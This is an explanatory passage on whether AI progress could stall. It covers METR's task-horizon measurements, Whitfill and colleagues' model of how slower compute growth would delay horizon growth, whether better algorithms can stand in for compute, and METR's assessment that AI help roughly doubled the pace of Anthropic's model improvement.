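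These results rule out a stall at the level of 2025, at least in software. A stall could still begin from a higher level, and some abilities may stall sooner than others. In METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. In one variant of the OECD's stall scenario, AI improves at programming and mathematics but not more widely. The weak results on judgement fit that variant, but it also assumes that AI cannot manage long tasks, which is no longer true in software.

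### A model of slower computing growth

If computing power grew more slowly, how much progress would be lost? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to answer this. It starts from two relationships:

- A model's task horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
- Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

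Over time, the second relationship makes the growth of algorithmic efficiency proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Computing power therefore contributes twice, once through larger training runs and once through the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If developers divide their compute between the two in constant proportions, the result is

*future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth*

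Growth here means how fast the logarithm increases, so halving fivefold growth a year gives about 2.2-fold growth a year (the square root of five). If compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves.

If AI's time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every seven months, AI would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) in 14 months, after roughly two doublings. If compute growth halved, each doubling would take 14 months and AI would need 29 months, a delay of just over a year. A year of work (about 2,000 hours) is 5.6 doublings away, so AI would reach it in 79 months instead of 40, a delay of more than three years. The delay is longer for longer tasks because reaching them takes more doublings at the slower pace.

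Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model then projects that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it projects a delay of seven years relative to the trend, because the 80% horizon is shorter and has further to grow.

The model implies that if compute stopped growing altogether, horizon growth would eventually fall towards zero. Researchers could still run experiments on the chips they had, so algorithms would keep improving for a while, but more and more slowly.

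The main evidence for the model is that both horizons and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates between 2018 and 2025, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. To test for a causal link, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms were nearly the same. Doubling training compute raised the horizon by about 37%. The relationship was nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with some levelling off at the top. Including that levelling off in the forecast increased the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. The comparison covers only two families of models, which is limited evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

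Progress has already been faster than forecast. On the seven-month trend, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would have reached 40 hours in early 2028, but GPT-6 Astra reached about that level in 2026. The model could explain the faster pace only if compute had also grown faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR has since examined one developer, Anthropic, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain its acceleration. Something other than compute must have contributed, and the model omits the most obvious candidate, research labour.

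### Can better algorithms replace computing power?

Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 because algorithms improved, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold gain a year from task horizons, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

If algorithmic gains continued without more compute, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow AI progress but not stall it. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year and algorithms have added roughly another threefold, for combined growth of about 15-fold a year. With compute flat, the threefold gain would remain, which on a logarithmic scale is about 40% of the previous progress.

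*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that much of the measured gain depends on scale, which is one reason to doubt that the gains would continue. Hobbs and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most important recent innovations brought little or no benefit in small models. If training runs stopped growing, developers would lose the extra benefit those innovations bring at each new scale, and might never discover others that only work in larger models.

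Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A researcher with a hundred promising changes to a training method but enough chips to test only ten will gain little by thinking of another hundred. Other researchers think this limit matters less, because people can choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones or learn more from each. Hobbs and colleagues also cite an analysis that found compute limits unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

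The dispute is about how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other. Whitfill and colleagues address it in a second version of their model, using an estimate for OpenAI in which labour accounts for about two thirds of the research input and compute for one third. Putting their figures together gives a simple formula for yearly growth:

*growth in horizon = (growth in compute)^0.6 × (growth in research labour)^0.29*

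OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. With that figure and fivefold growth in compute, the formula gives 3.0-fold growth in the horizon, close to the historical trend of about 3.3-fold. The table shows the results when compute growth slows, and when AI systems that do research make labour grow tenfold a year, a figure used only for illustration.

| Growth in compute | Growth in research labour | Growth in horizon |
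|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| none | 1.6-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 2.2-fold | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| none | 10-fold | 1.9-fold |

With only human researchers, halving compute growth removes a little under half of the progress, almost as much as in the simpler model. With tenfold growth in labour, progress is slightly faster than before, even with the same slowdown in compute. The formula assumes that extra labour always helps by the same proportion, however few chips there are. If the need for experiments limits research more than the formula assumes, the last two rows are too optimistic.

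### AI's contribution to AI research

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced task horizons, predicted that limits on compute would slow their growth somewhat. But it also predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons reached that range in 2026, and there are now signs that the second prediction was right.

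METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

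Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that scores on an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, progress without its help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

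Both figures could be far off. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The share due to AI is METR's judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The stronger case for acceleration depends on internal models that outsiders cannot test.

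Researchers' own impressions of how much AI helps are a poor guide. Hobbs and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower, although the developers believed they had worked faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a later experiment that measured results instead. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. This 1.8-times speed-up came from replacing a model released only months earlier, though the experiment was a pilot on a single task.

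Anthropic's progress sped up without a matching acceleration in its training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strictest view of compute limits, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute grows faster too. A limit could still appear later, once AI produces ideas much faster than the chips can test them. The speed-up also does not show that algorithms would keep improving if training runs stopped getting larger, because Anthropic's compute was still growing throughout. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its detailed analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

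AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. A company short of computing power has to choose between running more of these AI researchers, running their experiments and serving customers. That choice gets easier as a fixed number of chips can run more AI researchers of a given ability each year. But the extra researchers would still compete for the computing power that experiments need, and for now they are much better at carrying out well-defined tasks than at deciding which experiments are worth running. METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, though a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.
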